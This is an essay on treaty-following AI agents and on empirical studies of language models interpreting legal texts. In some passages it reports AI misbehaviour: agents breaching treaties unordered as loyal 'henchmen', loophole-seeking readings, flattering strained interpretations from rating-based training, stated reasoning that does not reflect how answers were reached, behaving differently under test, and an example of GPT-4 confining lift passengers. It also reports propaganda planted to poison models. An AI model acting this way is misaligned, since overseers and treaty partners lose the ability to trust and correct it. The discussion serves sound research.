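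Suppose two states have agreed that their agents will not attack each other's critical infrastructure. A ministry tells its agent to find out how a foreign port schedules ships, and the agent plans to enter the port's computer system. Before acting, it would write out its reasoning. It would find the clause the plan might breach and work through the plausible meanings of "attack" and "critical infrastructure". If the text did not settle the matter, it would turn to other law or to a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate how likely the plan is to breach the treaty and compare that with an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty itself might set. If the risk were too high, the agent would refuse and perhaps suggest another way to get the information.

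A full analysis before every action would take too much computing power. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could reuse stored reasoning from similar cases, consult specialised legal agents, or rely on a rough sense of when a legal question arises, as people do when they decide whether to call a lawyer. Developers would build the treaty into an agent as a technical limit, much as some companies already train models on a written set of principles. Maas and Olasunkanmi don't expect the agent to obey out of respect for the law or fear of punishment.

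### Why states might want such agents

Governments have trouble trusting each other's promises about AI. Inspectors who check how a government uses its agents may also learn its secrets, a problem that has hindered arms control before. A state that lags in AI may also doubt that a leading state will keep sharing the benefits once its lead makes it far more powerful. If the agents applied the treaty, governments would need fewer inspections, and the leading state would find it harder to break its promise.

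Maas and Olasunkanmi also worry about "henchmen", agents that are loyal to a government but ignore the law. Such an agent might breach a treaty to help its government, although no official ordered it. The other side could not tell whether the breach was ordered and would probably assume that it was. Human officials sometimes refuse an unlawful order, leak it to the press, or hold back because they fear prosecution or foreign sanctions, but an agent would have few such reasons to hesitate. In experiments that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

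The proposal would reduce inspections less than it seems to, because each government would still have to know that the other's agents follow the treaty, that nobody has altered them since, and that no unrestricted agents are running in a hidden data centre or under a private company's name. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that their proposal creates new verification problems while solving others. They suggest checking the models that run in data centres, or having every agent connect regularly to a certified server that audits samples of its legal reasoning. Such checks might expose fewer secrets than reviewing officials' instructions to their agents, but rival governments would have to agree on them.

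### Whether a machine may interpret a treaty

Articles 31 to 33 do not specify who may interpret a treaty, and Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that the Convention does not exclude AI systems. They raise the possible objection that the Convention requires good faith, which could be understood as a state of mind that a machine cannot have. They answer that lacking that state of mind would make it harder for an agent to apply all the rules, but would not disqualify it as an interpreter.

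That answer is too quick, because Article 31(1) makes good faith a condition of the whole exercise. A better reply is that courts cannot observe a government's state of mind either, and have to judge its honesty from what it does and how it justifies it. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate among scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025 over whether to identify mental states by what a subject actually experiences or by what best explains its behaviour. The participants split evenly over which approach suits humans, but most preferred some form of the second for AI, though many still doubted that AI systems have mental states at all. On that approach, an agent interprets in good faith if its readings, taken together, are those an honest interpreter would give. Another reply is that the duty of good faith also falls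 on the state, so a government that built an agent to search for loopholes would be acting in bad faith whether or not the agent has a mind.

The agent's interpretation would control what the agent does, but it would not bind the other parties or a court, or automatically count as the state's own position. Maas and Olasunkanmi call it an internal compliance mechanism. It resembles the advice a ministry lawyer gives before an operation, which a tribunal may later reject.

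This modest status leaves a loophole, because treaties bind states and a sophisticated agent might reason that a treaty does not apply to it. The simplest remedy is a clause stating that the treaty covers the parties' agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi also want the law to treat an agent's conduct as the deploying state's. They think the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow this without making the agent a legal person, because the state gives the instructions, supplies the computing power and can stop the agent. But the Commission's commentary requires people to have played some part in anything that counts as the state's act. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that the officials who deploy and instruct the agent meet this requirement, but they acknowledge that some scholars think treating the agent's conduct as the state's would need new law.

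### How an agent would apply Articles 31 and 32

Critics of AI in domestic courts object that a model's account of ordinary meaning can change with small changes in the question, and that the companies that build models have their own commercial interests. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that the ordinary meaning of a treaty term is not just its general usage, because the interpreter must also consider context, purpose and the other elements. This is correct as law, and the WTO's Appellate Body criticised the gambling panel for relying too mechanically on dictionaries. But their reply does not remove the objection, because the same model would also have to interpret the context and purpose.

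To identify a treaty's object and purpose, an agent needs to know why the parties set their limits. If a treaty only listed forbidden acts, an agent could find a harmful act that was not on the list. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore advise drafters to set out their aims fully in the preamble or the articles, so that an agent could apply the principle of effectiveness. The advice is sound, but a longer preamble also gives an interpreter more to argue from. In the Sehil case, the arbitrators relied partly on a few general words about fairness and stability when they decided that investors could skip the local courts.

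The agent would also need the agreements and instruments that form the treaty's context. Maas and Olasunkanmi infer that it would need frequent retraining, or a database of the parties' agreements to consult while it works. A database makes sense, but the context consists of documents connected with the treaty's conclusion, so the need for updates comes mainly from Article 31(3).

To follow subsequent agreements and practice, the agent would have to track what the parties declare and do. Maas and Olasunkanmi give as examples one government's explanatory memoranda and a joint body's resolutions, which carry very different weight. A memorandum shows what one government thinks, and under the whaling judgment even a joint body's resolution is not a subsequent agreement if a party withheld its support. A useful database would therefore have to record which parties supported each document, which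 objected, and which stayed silent when a reply was due.

The agent could take other treaties, custom and general principles into account where they are relevant and apply between the parties. It could also turn to the preparatory work and the circumstances of conclusion, such as an AI accident that had led to the treaty. But Maas and Olasunkanmi mention using these materials only to determine a doubtful meaning, not to confirm a clear one. The omission would matter because an agent that opened the records only when the text looked doubtful would never discover that a text it had found clear was not. Lawyers may skip the records because reading them takes weeks, but that reason is weaker for a model that can take in a long file at once.

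### Missing records and planted ones

Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the preparatory work an agent would need is often scattered across conference papers, and that the records of almost all treaties sponsored by the Council of Europe are closed. The European Convention on Human Rights must be an exception, since Fitzmaurice relied on its drafts in *Golder*. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that human interpreters face the same gaps and do not always search thoroughly. For a new treaty, the parties could keep an authoritative digital file of the drafts, meeting records, later agreements and relevant rulings.

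A digital file would have helped in several of the earlier disputes. It would leave out what delegates said outside the meetings, and the parties would have to decide whether to include records that only some of them had approved. For existing treaties, it could include only the records that have survived.

False records are a greater danger than missing ones. Deeks and Hollis, in *Large Language Models and International Law*, warn that lawyers and officials may come to treat a model's answers as the law. States would then have a reason to publish large amounts of material supporting their own views, so that models trained on it repeat them. They also suspect that the amount of material on a question may influence a model more than who wrote it. A model might then give more weight to a thousand news articles than to one government statement, although only the statement is evidence of what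 a state accepts.

Propagandists already seem to be trying something similar with news. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that republish pro-Russian propaganda. The network had begun publishing as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least 33 per cent of the time. These figures concern news, not law, and the rate depends heavily on which questions the testers ask. But a similar campaign could invent a record of how the parties had applied a treaty, and an agent that relied on it would read the treaty differently under Article 31(3).

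Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that human readers are also exposed to forgeries, especially if they rely on chatbots. For an AI-guiding treaty, they suggest that agents should accept only authenticated records of practice. This is their best reply, and it would keep out forgeries, but not genuine statements that a government made only to influence the agents. Agents would also miss some real practice, because statutes, court rulings and even silence can count, and silence leaves no record to authenticate.

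They also suggest that the agents' own recorded decisions could serve as state practice and so protect the treaty's meaning against false evidence. They acknowledge that this is contentious because the decisions would have to count as the state's own. Another problem is that subsequent practice has to show an understanding that the parties share, and decisions that no official has read do not show one, however many there are. If agents then relied on those decisions to interpret the treaty, they would be treating their own earlier interpretations as evidence of what the parties understood.

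### The best reading or a defensible one

Sometimes several readings fit a treaty's purpose, and one of them is much better for one party. An agent could then look for the best reading, as a neutral judge would, or for any defensible reading that suits its state, as a government's lawyer may. Maas and Olasunkanmi see a case for each. If every agent took the best reading, the parties would apply the treaty in the same way, and the arrangement would be more stable. But Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that a state would deploy an agent that ignored the state's interests. They leave the choice open, and add that differences between agents may be tolerable if the treaty gives the agents little latitude or the parties will overlook small discrepancies.

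The Young Loan dispute shows what could happen when the discrepancy is larger. Both sides had a defensible reading, so a German agent and a French agent would have calculated different payments, and each would have counted as following the treaty. Lawyers can argue for a favourable reading without much harm, because the other side will answer and a tribunal may decide, but an agent acts on its reading at once. If the treaty limits what the agent may do inside its own government's networks, the other side might not learn of that reading for a long time. With such agents, a treaty would reliably prevent only actions that no lawyer could defend. That has some value, but it is much less than the assurance that gave states a reason to want treaty-following agents.

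One possible compromise is to limit how much legal risk an agent may accept. A treaty could let an agent favour its state among readings that are clearly lawful, but require it to refuse or ask a human when a serious interpreter would see a breach. The agent would have to estimate the risk honestly, but developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which tends to produce answers that people want to hear. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that such an agent might offer its government a strained interpretation, or assume unlikely facts under which the plan would be lawful.

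### How much other law to consult

Under Article 31(3)(c), an agent might have to search a huge body of treaties, custom and case law before each decision, and some of those rules would conflict. Maas and Olasunkanmi offer three ways to limit the search. States could require less rigour where a full search would be too burdensome. They could draft the treaty so that it anticipates conflicts with other rules, perhaps with AI systems helping to find them. The agent could also consult one other area of law at a time, chosen by reasoning or at random, and stop once it found guidance.

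Careful drafting is the most promising of these. An agent that stops at the first useful rule may miss one that points the other way, and if agents consult the rules in random order, two of them could reach different results from the same law. Stopping early would also be a poor way to apply systemic integration. In its climate opinion, the International Court read the Paris Agreement together with the customary duty to prevent environmental harm. An agent that stopped after the 1992 climate convention might never have reached that duty.

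### Treaties in several languages

Maas and Olasunkanmi ask whether AI-guiding treaties should have several authentic texts, but they do not answer the question. Agents might diverge if each relied on its own state's version, but they might also reach more stable interpretations by using the other versions to clarify doubtful terms.

Article 33 favours comparing a treaty's language versions. Since the versions are presumed to mean the same, an agent could start with one, but it could not ignore a difference it found. Officials seldom check versions they cannot read, but a model trained on many languages could compare all of them each time. It could have compared the versions of the treaty between Mexico and Slovakia, which nobody in the negotiating room could do. If each agent read only one version, the Young Loan problem would return, even if the agents had no bias towards their own state.

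Comparing the texts reveals a discrepancy but does not always resolve it. In the Turkmenistan cases, linguists disagreed about the same Russian phrase. Agents may also read some languages better than others. Deeks and Hollis note that OpenAI has not disclosed how much of ChatGPT's training data is in languages other than English. A model trained on far less Slovak than English might in effect let the English text prevail, although the treaty makes the two texts equal. It would be better to compare the texts before signature, when the negotiators can still correct them or agree that one prevails.

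Agents could also diverge because some countries apply treaties only through domestic legislation. An agent that followed that legislation might use its country's own rules of interpretation, which can differ from the Vienna rules. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that in many cases such an agent should refer directly to the treaty.

### Special rules and a human tribunal

Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that states give their agents treaties with their own rules of interpretation, instead of relying on the default rules. The parties could refine these rules through later agreements. A treaty could also define terms that have no settled meaning, such as "self-replication" or "steganographic communication" (hiding messages inside ordinary-looking content). Maas and Olasunkanmi rely on Article 31(4), but that paragraph concerns the special meaning of a term, not the method of interpretation. Their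 stronger argument is that the parties can agree on a different method because the Vienna rules are not peremptory norms, which are the rules of international law that states may never depart from.

One rule in the proposal would direct agents to look mainly at how other treaty-following agents apply the treaty. This would encourage uniform readings and reduce the effect of planted documents. But it could turn an early mistake into the accepted meaning, particularly if many agents were copies of one model. A state that ran more agents than its partners would also produce more of the practice that agents consult. States that adopted this rule would need officials to review the agents' readings regularly.

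No treaty can anticipate every case, so Maas and Olasunkanmi also recommend a tribunal with authority to interpret it. The tribunal would rule on incidents and could decide hypothetical cases in advance. Agents would consult its rulings and eventually extrapolate from them, which would tie their readings to the judgment of people the parties chose. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which interprets the United Nations treaty on that subject, is one precedent.

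The Turkmenistan cases support the idea, because a single standing tribunal could have settled the meaning of the disputed clause in 2012, while three separately appointed tribunals never did. Advance rulings are especially important for agents, because arbitration can take years and an agent may need an answer in seconds.

A tribunal also takes some control away from the states. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that if its interpretations move too far from what the parties intended, the agents' behaviour will change too, and states may withdraw. After losing the gambling case, the United States withdrew the commitment that the WTO's adjudicators had found in its schedule. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that a new tribunal would be hard to attach to an existing treaty whose current interpreters do not want to lose authority.

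### Criticism, and the state of the agents

Some published criticism of law-following AI also applies to treaties. O'Keefe and colleagues, who include Maas, report a concern that automated compliance could give full force to rules that people seldom enforce and never meant to apply so strictly. States also tolerate minor breaches of treaties, sometimes to avoid a quarrel, and an agent that refused every doubtful act would remove that flexibility. Workshop participants also asked whether an agent should follow the text or the purpose of a law. Article 31 requires treaty interpreters to consider both, but the Turkmenistan rulings show how much choice that leaves them.

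The laws of war are a hard case. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and lawyers doubt that anyone can write a formula for that comparison. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a weapon that is too permissive would kill civilians unnecessarily, while one that is too cautious might refuse to attack a lawful target and endanger the soldiers who depend on it. This suggests that states should start with treaties whose terms they can define closely.

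Maas and Olasunkanmi thought the agents available when they wrote were probably too brittle and unreliable for immediate use, and advised human lawyers to keep forming their own interpretations. They were particularly concerned that the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. Deeks and Hollis found an example with a version of ChatGPT whose data ended in July 2024. It correctly described how lawyers identify customary law, but when they asked it to support its account of ten states' positions, it cited only a report by a university centre that contained no evidence about any of them.

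This weakens one of the main benefits of the Vienna rules. Written reasons let critics find weak steps in a ruling, but only if those steps contributed to the result. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that states could test an agent until all of them accepted its readings, without knowing how it reached them. We also assess human judges largely by whether they decide similar cases consistently. But people have some reason to assume that a judge uses legal concepts much as the drafters did, and Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that this may not hold for AI. They also note that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

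Models have since become better at legal work. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's later model o3 earned several A+ grades. But exams mainly reward skill in legal argument, which an agent could also use to justify a breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that a skilled enough agent could defend a bad interpretation so well that the lawyers reviewing it would miss the flaw.

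## Tests of language models on disputed wording

Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could test a treaty-following agent until they all accept its readings. So far researchers have mostly tested language models on insurance policies, statutes and AI rulebooks, and mostly in English. The closest thing to a test on treaties is a few informal questions that Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT while surveying how international lawyers might use such models.

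### Two treaty terms

One question was whether the term "national origin" in the international convention against racial discrimination includes a person's current nationality. Qatar's case against the United Arab Emirates had depended partly on this question, and the majority of the International Court of Justice held that the term does not include it. ChatGPT gave the same answer without citing the case. This is weak evidence of skill in interpretation, because the dispute had been public for years before the model's training data ended, and ChatGPT may have repeated a result from that data.

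The other question concerned the Warsaw Convention of 1929, which makes airlines liable when an "accident" on board injures or kills a passenger. In 2004 the United States Supreme Court held that the word covered a crew's refusal to help a passenger whose existing illness got worse during the flight. Deeks and Hollis asked whether an average person in 2003 would have understood "accident" to include a flight attendant's omissions that led to a death. ChatGPT answered no, and gave the same answer about the states that were parties in 2003 and about what the parties had intended in 1929.

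ChatGPT's reading was narrower than the Supreme Court's, but that doesn't make it wrong, because a national court can't settle a treaty's meaning for the other parties. The wording of the question may also have influenced the answer. Deeks and Hollis asked about omissions, and a refusal is easier to call an event than an omission is. They also asked about the English word, although the Warsaw Convention's only authentic text is French.

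Their two longer case studies were about finding and drafting law. In the first, they asked ChatGPT and Meta AI which rules had become customary law and which states supported them. ChatGPT found a 2017 Nigerian statute against torture that a foreign lawyer might easily miss. It also claimed that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles. When they asked for evidence, its sources showed only that Australia supports a limit of twelve miles for itself, and ChatGPT conceded that it had no evidence of an objection. Meta AI invented a ruling of the International Court on the death penalty. An AI agent would need the same kind of evidence of state practice to establish subsequent practice under Article 31(3)(b).

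In the second study, ChatGPT and Copilot drafted a treaty banning AI from nuclear command and control, and ChatGPT also drafted an extradition treaty between the United States and China. Deeks and Hollis thought the drafts were good starting points. The extradition draft let either state refuse to hand over someone who faced persecution, which is unusual in American treaties but sensible in this one.

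ChatGPT could describe the legal method for identifying customary international law without following it. A model could likewise recite Article 31 without applying it, so a test has to examine what changes the model's answers as well as how the model explains them.

### Ordinary meaning

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker of English would understand a legal text, and most experiments on models and legal wording start from that question. Asking a model became prominent with *Generative Interpretation* (2023), in which the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed using language models to read contracts. They argued that courts' usual methods are costly and often fail to establish what the parties wanted. They thought models, which take a word's context into account, were good enough for many cases that now require more expensive methods, and they supported this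 with examples from contract disputes.

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about disputed wording in two cases. In an insurance dispute, he asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" because the insured contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline. The other case concerned whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them. Newsom reasoned that models learn from a wide range of writing, from novels to online comments, so they can show how people normally use words. In the second case he described models more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries.

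In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (2024), Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 whether objects such as a bus, a bicycle and a skateboard are "vehicles". They asked each question 100 times and compared the replies with survey answers from more than 2,800 English speakers. They chose GPT-3.5 over the newer GPT-4 because they wanted to see how the replies varied, not only the single best answer.

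Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, ran a much larger experiment on insurance. They used 138 short scenarios adapted from real policies, each with answers from about 30 Americans on whether the policy covered the loss. They gave every scenario to 15 models, asking the question in nine forms. Some forms reversed the order of "yes" and "no" or offered two options. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the person was covered, or that the person was not covered.

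The answers depended heavily on the form of the question. All nine forms produced the same judgment in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Asking a large version of Meta's Llama model whether it agreed that someone was *not* covered, instead of whether it agreed that they were, changed the share of scenarios it treated as covered by about 45 percentage points. Three models each gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked a plain yes-or-no question.

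These figures understate GPT-4's consistency. It gave the same answer to all nine forms of the question in only 5 scenarios, but in another 63 only one form changed its answer. One of the forms asked whether the model disagreed that a person was not covered, which many people would also find confusing. Still, even without the four most troublesome forms, only a third of the judgments across the models were consistent. A party to a dispute could therefore keep rewording the question until a model gave the answer the party wanted.

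The models matched human opinion moderately at best. GPT-4 did better than any other model, and its answers to the plain question explained 60 per cent of the variation in the share of people who thought a loss was covered. With a cut-off chosen from the human answers themselves, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing "covered". In one scenario, an artist's cracked bathtub leaks paint through the floor, and her policy covers water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17 per cent of people thought the loss was covered.

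Purushothama and colleagues discuss another study, by Martínez, in which GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople to 78 per cent of questions taken from decided American cases. Martínez thought models could track the public's view at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that the two studies' results are broadly compatible, but object to relying on a tool that errs about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it is wrong. They and Martínez disagree about what to compare a model with. If judges misjudge the public's understanding just as often, the model's error rate alone is no reason to exclude it, though its sensitivity to wording might be.

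Other researchers tried smaller changes. Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman's work, and found that models' answers varied considerably. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) showed that very subtle changes to Newsom's two questions could reverse a chatbot's answer. Repeating a question can also change the answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, put 500 questions from real cases to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, asking which side should win. Even at the setting that makes answers least random, all three models sometimes favoured different sides when given exactly the same text.

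Most of these models are old. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and the open models that Purushothama and colleagues used had little of the later training that commercial systems now get. The researchers chose them partly to test Newsom's claim that exposure to huge amounts of text is enough. They report a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was fairly stable across different wordings when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not match people's closely. Instability may therefore be easier to fix than this mismatch, and a more stable model would still need to be checked against the meaning it is supposed to find.

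*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article by Grimmelmann and colleagues in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, separates these two problems. The reliability gap is that the methods may not give consistent results. The epistemic gap is that even consistent results may not measure what a judge wants to know, and large training sets and persuasive prose do not close it. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, likewise dispute that a model's answers are empirical evidence that can reduce judges' subjective choices.

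Waldon and colleagues suggest a more limited use: judges could use a chatbot to find arguments they have overlooked and check those arguments themselves, but should not ask it what a term means. They also recommend trying several models and questions and recording the settings. This approach would suit a ministry lawyer preparing advice, but an agent that has to act within seconds has no judge to check its arguments.

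It is harder to establish how the parties understood the wording of a treaty, because they may speak dozens of languages. A survey of the American public would not have shown what foreign negotiators understood by the schedule in the gambling dispute. The insurance experiments therefore provide little evidence of whether a model can interpret a treaty well, but a model whose answer depends on whether "yes" or "no" comes first is unsuitable under any theory of interpretation.

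### The same question in several languages

A treaty with several authentic texts should impose the same duties whichever language an official uses. Engel (2024), in *Experimental Comparative Law 2.0?*, tested whether the language of a question changes a model's answer to a legal problem. He wrote one short case and translated it into German, French and Italian. In the case, a caterer agrees to supply 200 wedding meals with guinea fowl at 90 euros each. Bird flu then stops poultry deliveries within the country, and imports cost more. The caterer refuses to deliver unless the customer pays 120 euros per meal.

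Engel asked GPT-3.5 four questions about whether the contract should change: how a court would decide, whether the customer could be expected to agree, whether a change would be fair, and whether it would be just. He collected 100 answers for each combination of question and language. When he asked about the court, the model predicted a higher price in more than two thirds of its answers in German, about half in English and little more than a third in French. In Italian it almost always predicted that the court would refuse. The differences between Italian and the other languages were statistically significant for all four questions.

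The model may have picked up differences between national laws. The German civil code allows courts to adjust a contract when circumstances change significantly. French law traditionally required parties to perform the contract as agreed, until a 2016 reform let a party ask for renegotiation. The Italian code lets the burdened party ask to end the contract, which is not the same as raising the price. Engel's rival explanation is that the answers reflect social attitudes. Surveys of trust and political views rank the four countries in a broadly similar order. With only four countries, neither explanation is easy to rule out.

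Translation may account for part of the effect. For one question, Engel used "kann erwartet werden" in German, which can describe what one can reasonably demand of someone, and "on peut s'attendre" in French, which is closer to asking what is likely. Translation cannot explain the whole pattern, since the main differences also appeared in the questions about fairness and justice.

The experiment has narrower implications for treaties than its results suggest. Engel never told the model which country's law applied, and he gave it no rule to interpret. Someone who asks in Italian about a contract probably wants to know about Italian law, so a different answer in Italian need not be a mistake. Engel also picked the case that had given the clearest results in an earlier project. The model version dates from November 2023. He tried GPT-4 and GPT-4o too, but their answers varied too little between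 runs for him to study their distribution. Newer models could still give different answers in different languages, even if their answers in each language barely vary.

More recent work supports the view that models use language as a clue to which law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested seven models from American and Chinese developers on questions whose answers depend on a country's institutions. The language of the question shifted which country's framework the models assumed, in the same direction for all seven. The shift persisted when researchers told the models to give one direct answer instead of a comparison.

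The language of a question seems to matter less when the question names the law. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models in English and Arabic on the European Union's data protection regulation and Saudi Arabia's data protection law. The differences between languages were small and inconsistent, although the researchers had expected worse answers in Arabic. In both languages, the models invented citations in response to about 30 per cent of trap questions. The choice of law made a much larger difference. Accuracy was between 89 and 93 per cent on the European regulation and between 29 and 46 per cent on the Saudi law, probably because the models were trained on far less text about the latter. Asking in Arabic did not improve their answers on Saudi law.

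An agent that needs the practice of every party to a treaty might answer a Saudi official as well in Arabic as in English, and still know much less about what Saudi Arabia has done than about what European governments have done. A database of authenticated practice would reduce that problem more than better translation would.

The best models are now quite consistent on simple questions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), researchers asked eight models how they would vote on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Some of the results were:

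| Model | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% of votes |
| Claude | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek | 81.2% |
| Llama | 58.3% |
| Mistral | 50.0% |

Mistral supported 17 per cent of the proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh. The second figure exaggerates the change, because Mistral refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions. The test covered political choices rather than interpretations of a rule, so a model with a high score might still read two authentic texts differently. Even so, the gap between models is a reason not to assume that agents from different developers would be equally consistent.

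In other studies the effect of language depended on the task. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on rating the fairness of clauses in online terms of service. The model did best in Polish, but its results in English were comparable after the researchers instructed it more firmly to be objective. In *LEXam* (2025), newer models graded law exam answers. Their marks followed those of human graders less closely in German than in English, although language had no statistically significant effect on the size of the differences between model and human marks.

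The language of an instruction can also change a model's response when the content stays the same. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) tested models on translating and summarising sensitive criminal court texts that existed in several languages. Two of the models refused more often when the instruction was in the language of the original text than when it was in the language of the output. The odds of refusal were about 1.6 times as high for Llama and 2.6 times as high for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. An agent reading evidence of war crimes under a treaty could likewise miss a document in one language that it would have read in another.

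### Telling models how to interpret

The studies described so far mostly asked for a meaning without specifying a method. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether models agree more when told how to interpret. They used AI rulebooks, which resemble treaties more than insurance policies do because they contain broad principles meant to cover unforeseen situations.

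They first show how much such principles leave open. In one example, GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. Two passengers want to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, despite a government order to stay where they are. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, and later released them on the grounds that continued confinement might do more harm than good.

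For their main experiment, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published rulebook for its Claude models. They asked five open models from 2024 and 2025, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether a chatbot's responses in real conversations with users complied with a rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This happened in more than 85 per cent of conversations for a rule on equality and fair treatment, and for another requiring the response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

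He and colleagues measured disagreement by Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of interpreters giving each answer. For five yes-or-no answers from five models, *H* is 0 when all are the same, about 0.72 when one differs and about 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers then averaged *H* over 5,000 conversations for the five rules that had caused the most disagreement.

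Next they gave all five models the same strategy for reading the rule, chosen from 12 based on American principles for interpreting statutes. One told the models to read narrowly and keep to the text, and another to read broadly in line with the rule's purpose. The other ten were more specific, such as reading a principle as a whole or not adding cases that it omits. Disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models received no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

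Without instructions, all five models tended to read rules broadly, but most read a ban on harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions narrowly. In treaty interpretation, a model that fills gaps from a rule's purpose is closer to the majority in *Golder* than to Fitzmaurice. If several states used similar models, their agents might agree on duties that the states had never accepted.

The finding that a shared method reduces disagreement is encouraging for the Vienna rules, but the comparison is imperfect. Each strategy mostly emphasises one consideration, while Article 31 requires a reader to combine text, context and purpose without ranking them. An instruction to read narrowly leaves less to judgement than an instruction to weigh everything. The Turkmenistan tribunals applied the same articles and still disagreed, so disagreement among models would not be surprising. He and colleagues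 also did not use drafting records, which AI rulebooks usually lack.

The researchers also tried rewriting the rules. A small model proposed new wording, and a larger one judged it under all 12 strategies. One rule originally said that a response must "minimize overall threats to humanity", and the revision said that it must prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm. Average entropy on new conversations fell from 0.413 to 0.033. The researchers asked seven people whether the changes altered the rules' meaning, and chose revisions that most of the seven did not think had changed it substantially.

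One original rule required a response to discourage and oppose torture, but the revised rule only forbids it to promote or condone torture. A response that ignores torture could satisfy the revised rule but not the original. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee the result the rulemaker intended. A treaty lawyer would probably be stricter, because revising a treaty in this way would need the parties' agreement.

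Agreement between models does not prove that they are right either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that asking a model for an ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer to find, whereas most critics concentrate on whether the model can find it. Some terms are unsettled because reasonable people disagree about them, and a model that always picks one reading can hide this disagreement. Lawmakers sometimes want ambiguity, as He and colleagues accept.

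*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. They agreed where the marking rules were explicit. Where the rules did not specify how to treat a missing legal citation, two examiners adopted one coherent reading and the third adopted another. Twenty-two models came close to the two examiners' marks, and none consistently followed the third. If models agreed this much on a treaty, they might give one party's defensible reading no support, and their number would make the result look more certain than it was.

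*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) comes closer to testing a treaty court's method. It uses freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and compares three conditions. In one the model gets no method, in another a legal expert sets out the court's steps, and in the third the model first works out the steps from the court's own guide to its case law. This design could be adapted to the Vienna rules. But the court developed these steps for one article of one treaty, so following them is a different task from interpreting an article that no court has yet explained.

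### What remains untested

The studies above cover the steps of Articles 31 to 33 very unevenly:

| Step | Closest evidence | What nobody in these studies tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | many experiments, mostly in English | treaty terms in their full context |
| Context, object and purpose | He and colleagues' strategies | weighing them together, as Article 31 requires |
| Later agreement, practice and other law | Deeks and Hollis's questions about custom | giving each document its proper weight |
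| Special meaning | none | who has to prove it |
| Preparatory work | none | confirming a meaning, or determining a doubtful one |
| Several authentic texts | questions asked in different languages | comparing and reconciling two texts of one rule |

The last omission matters most for a treaty in several languages. Researchers varied the language of the question, but an interpreter also has to deal with differences between the texts. A model that relied on the English text both times might answer identically in English and Russian, and so look consistent while ignoring the Russian text.

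A proper test could begin with invented treaties, because a model cannot have learnt the rulings on them. Treaty lawyers would write short agreements in two or more authentic languages, with a preamble, drafting records and a history of later practice. In some agreements, the language versions would differ in ways a reader could reconcile, as the creditors' and Germany's texts arguably did in the Young Loan case. In others, the versions would match exactly, to test whether a model reports discrepancies that do not exist.

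Researchers would then change one thing at a time. They could ask the question in each language, reverse the order of the texts, or remove one of them. Reversing the order should not change the answer, but removing a text that clarifies the other should. They could add a later resolution that every party supported, then replace it with one that a party had opposed. A model that treated the two resolutions alike would contradict the whaling judgment. Researchers could also plant many news articles about the treaty, which should not count as the parties' practice.

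Lawyers disagree about whether drafting records can unsettle a reading that seemed clear, so tests that use these records need more care. Researchers should record which approach a model takes and whether it does so consistently, but should not mark either approach as wrong.

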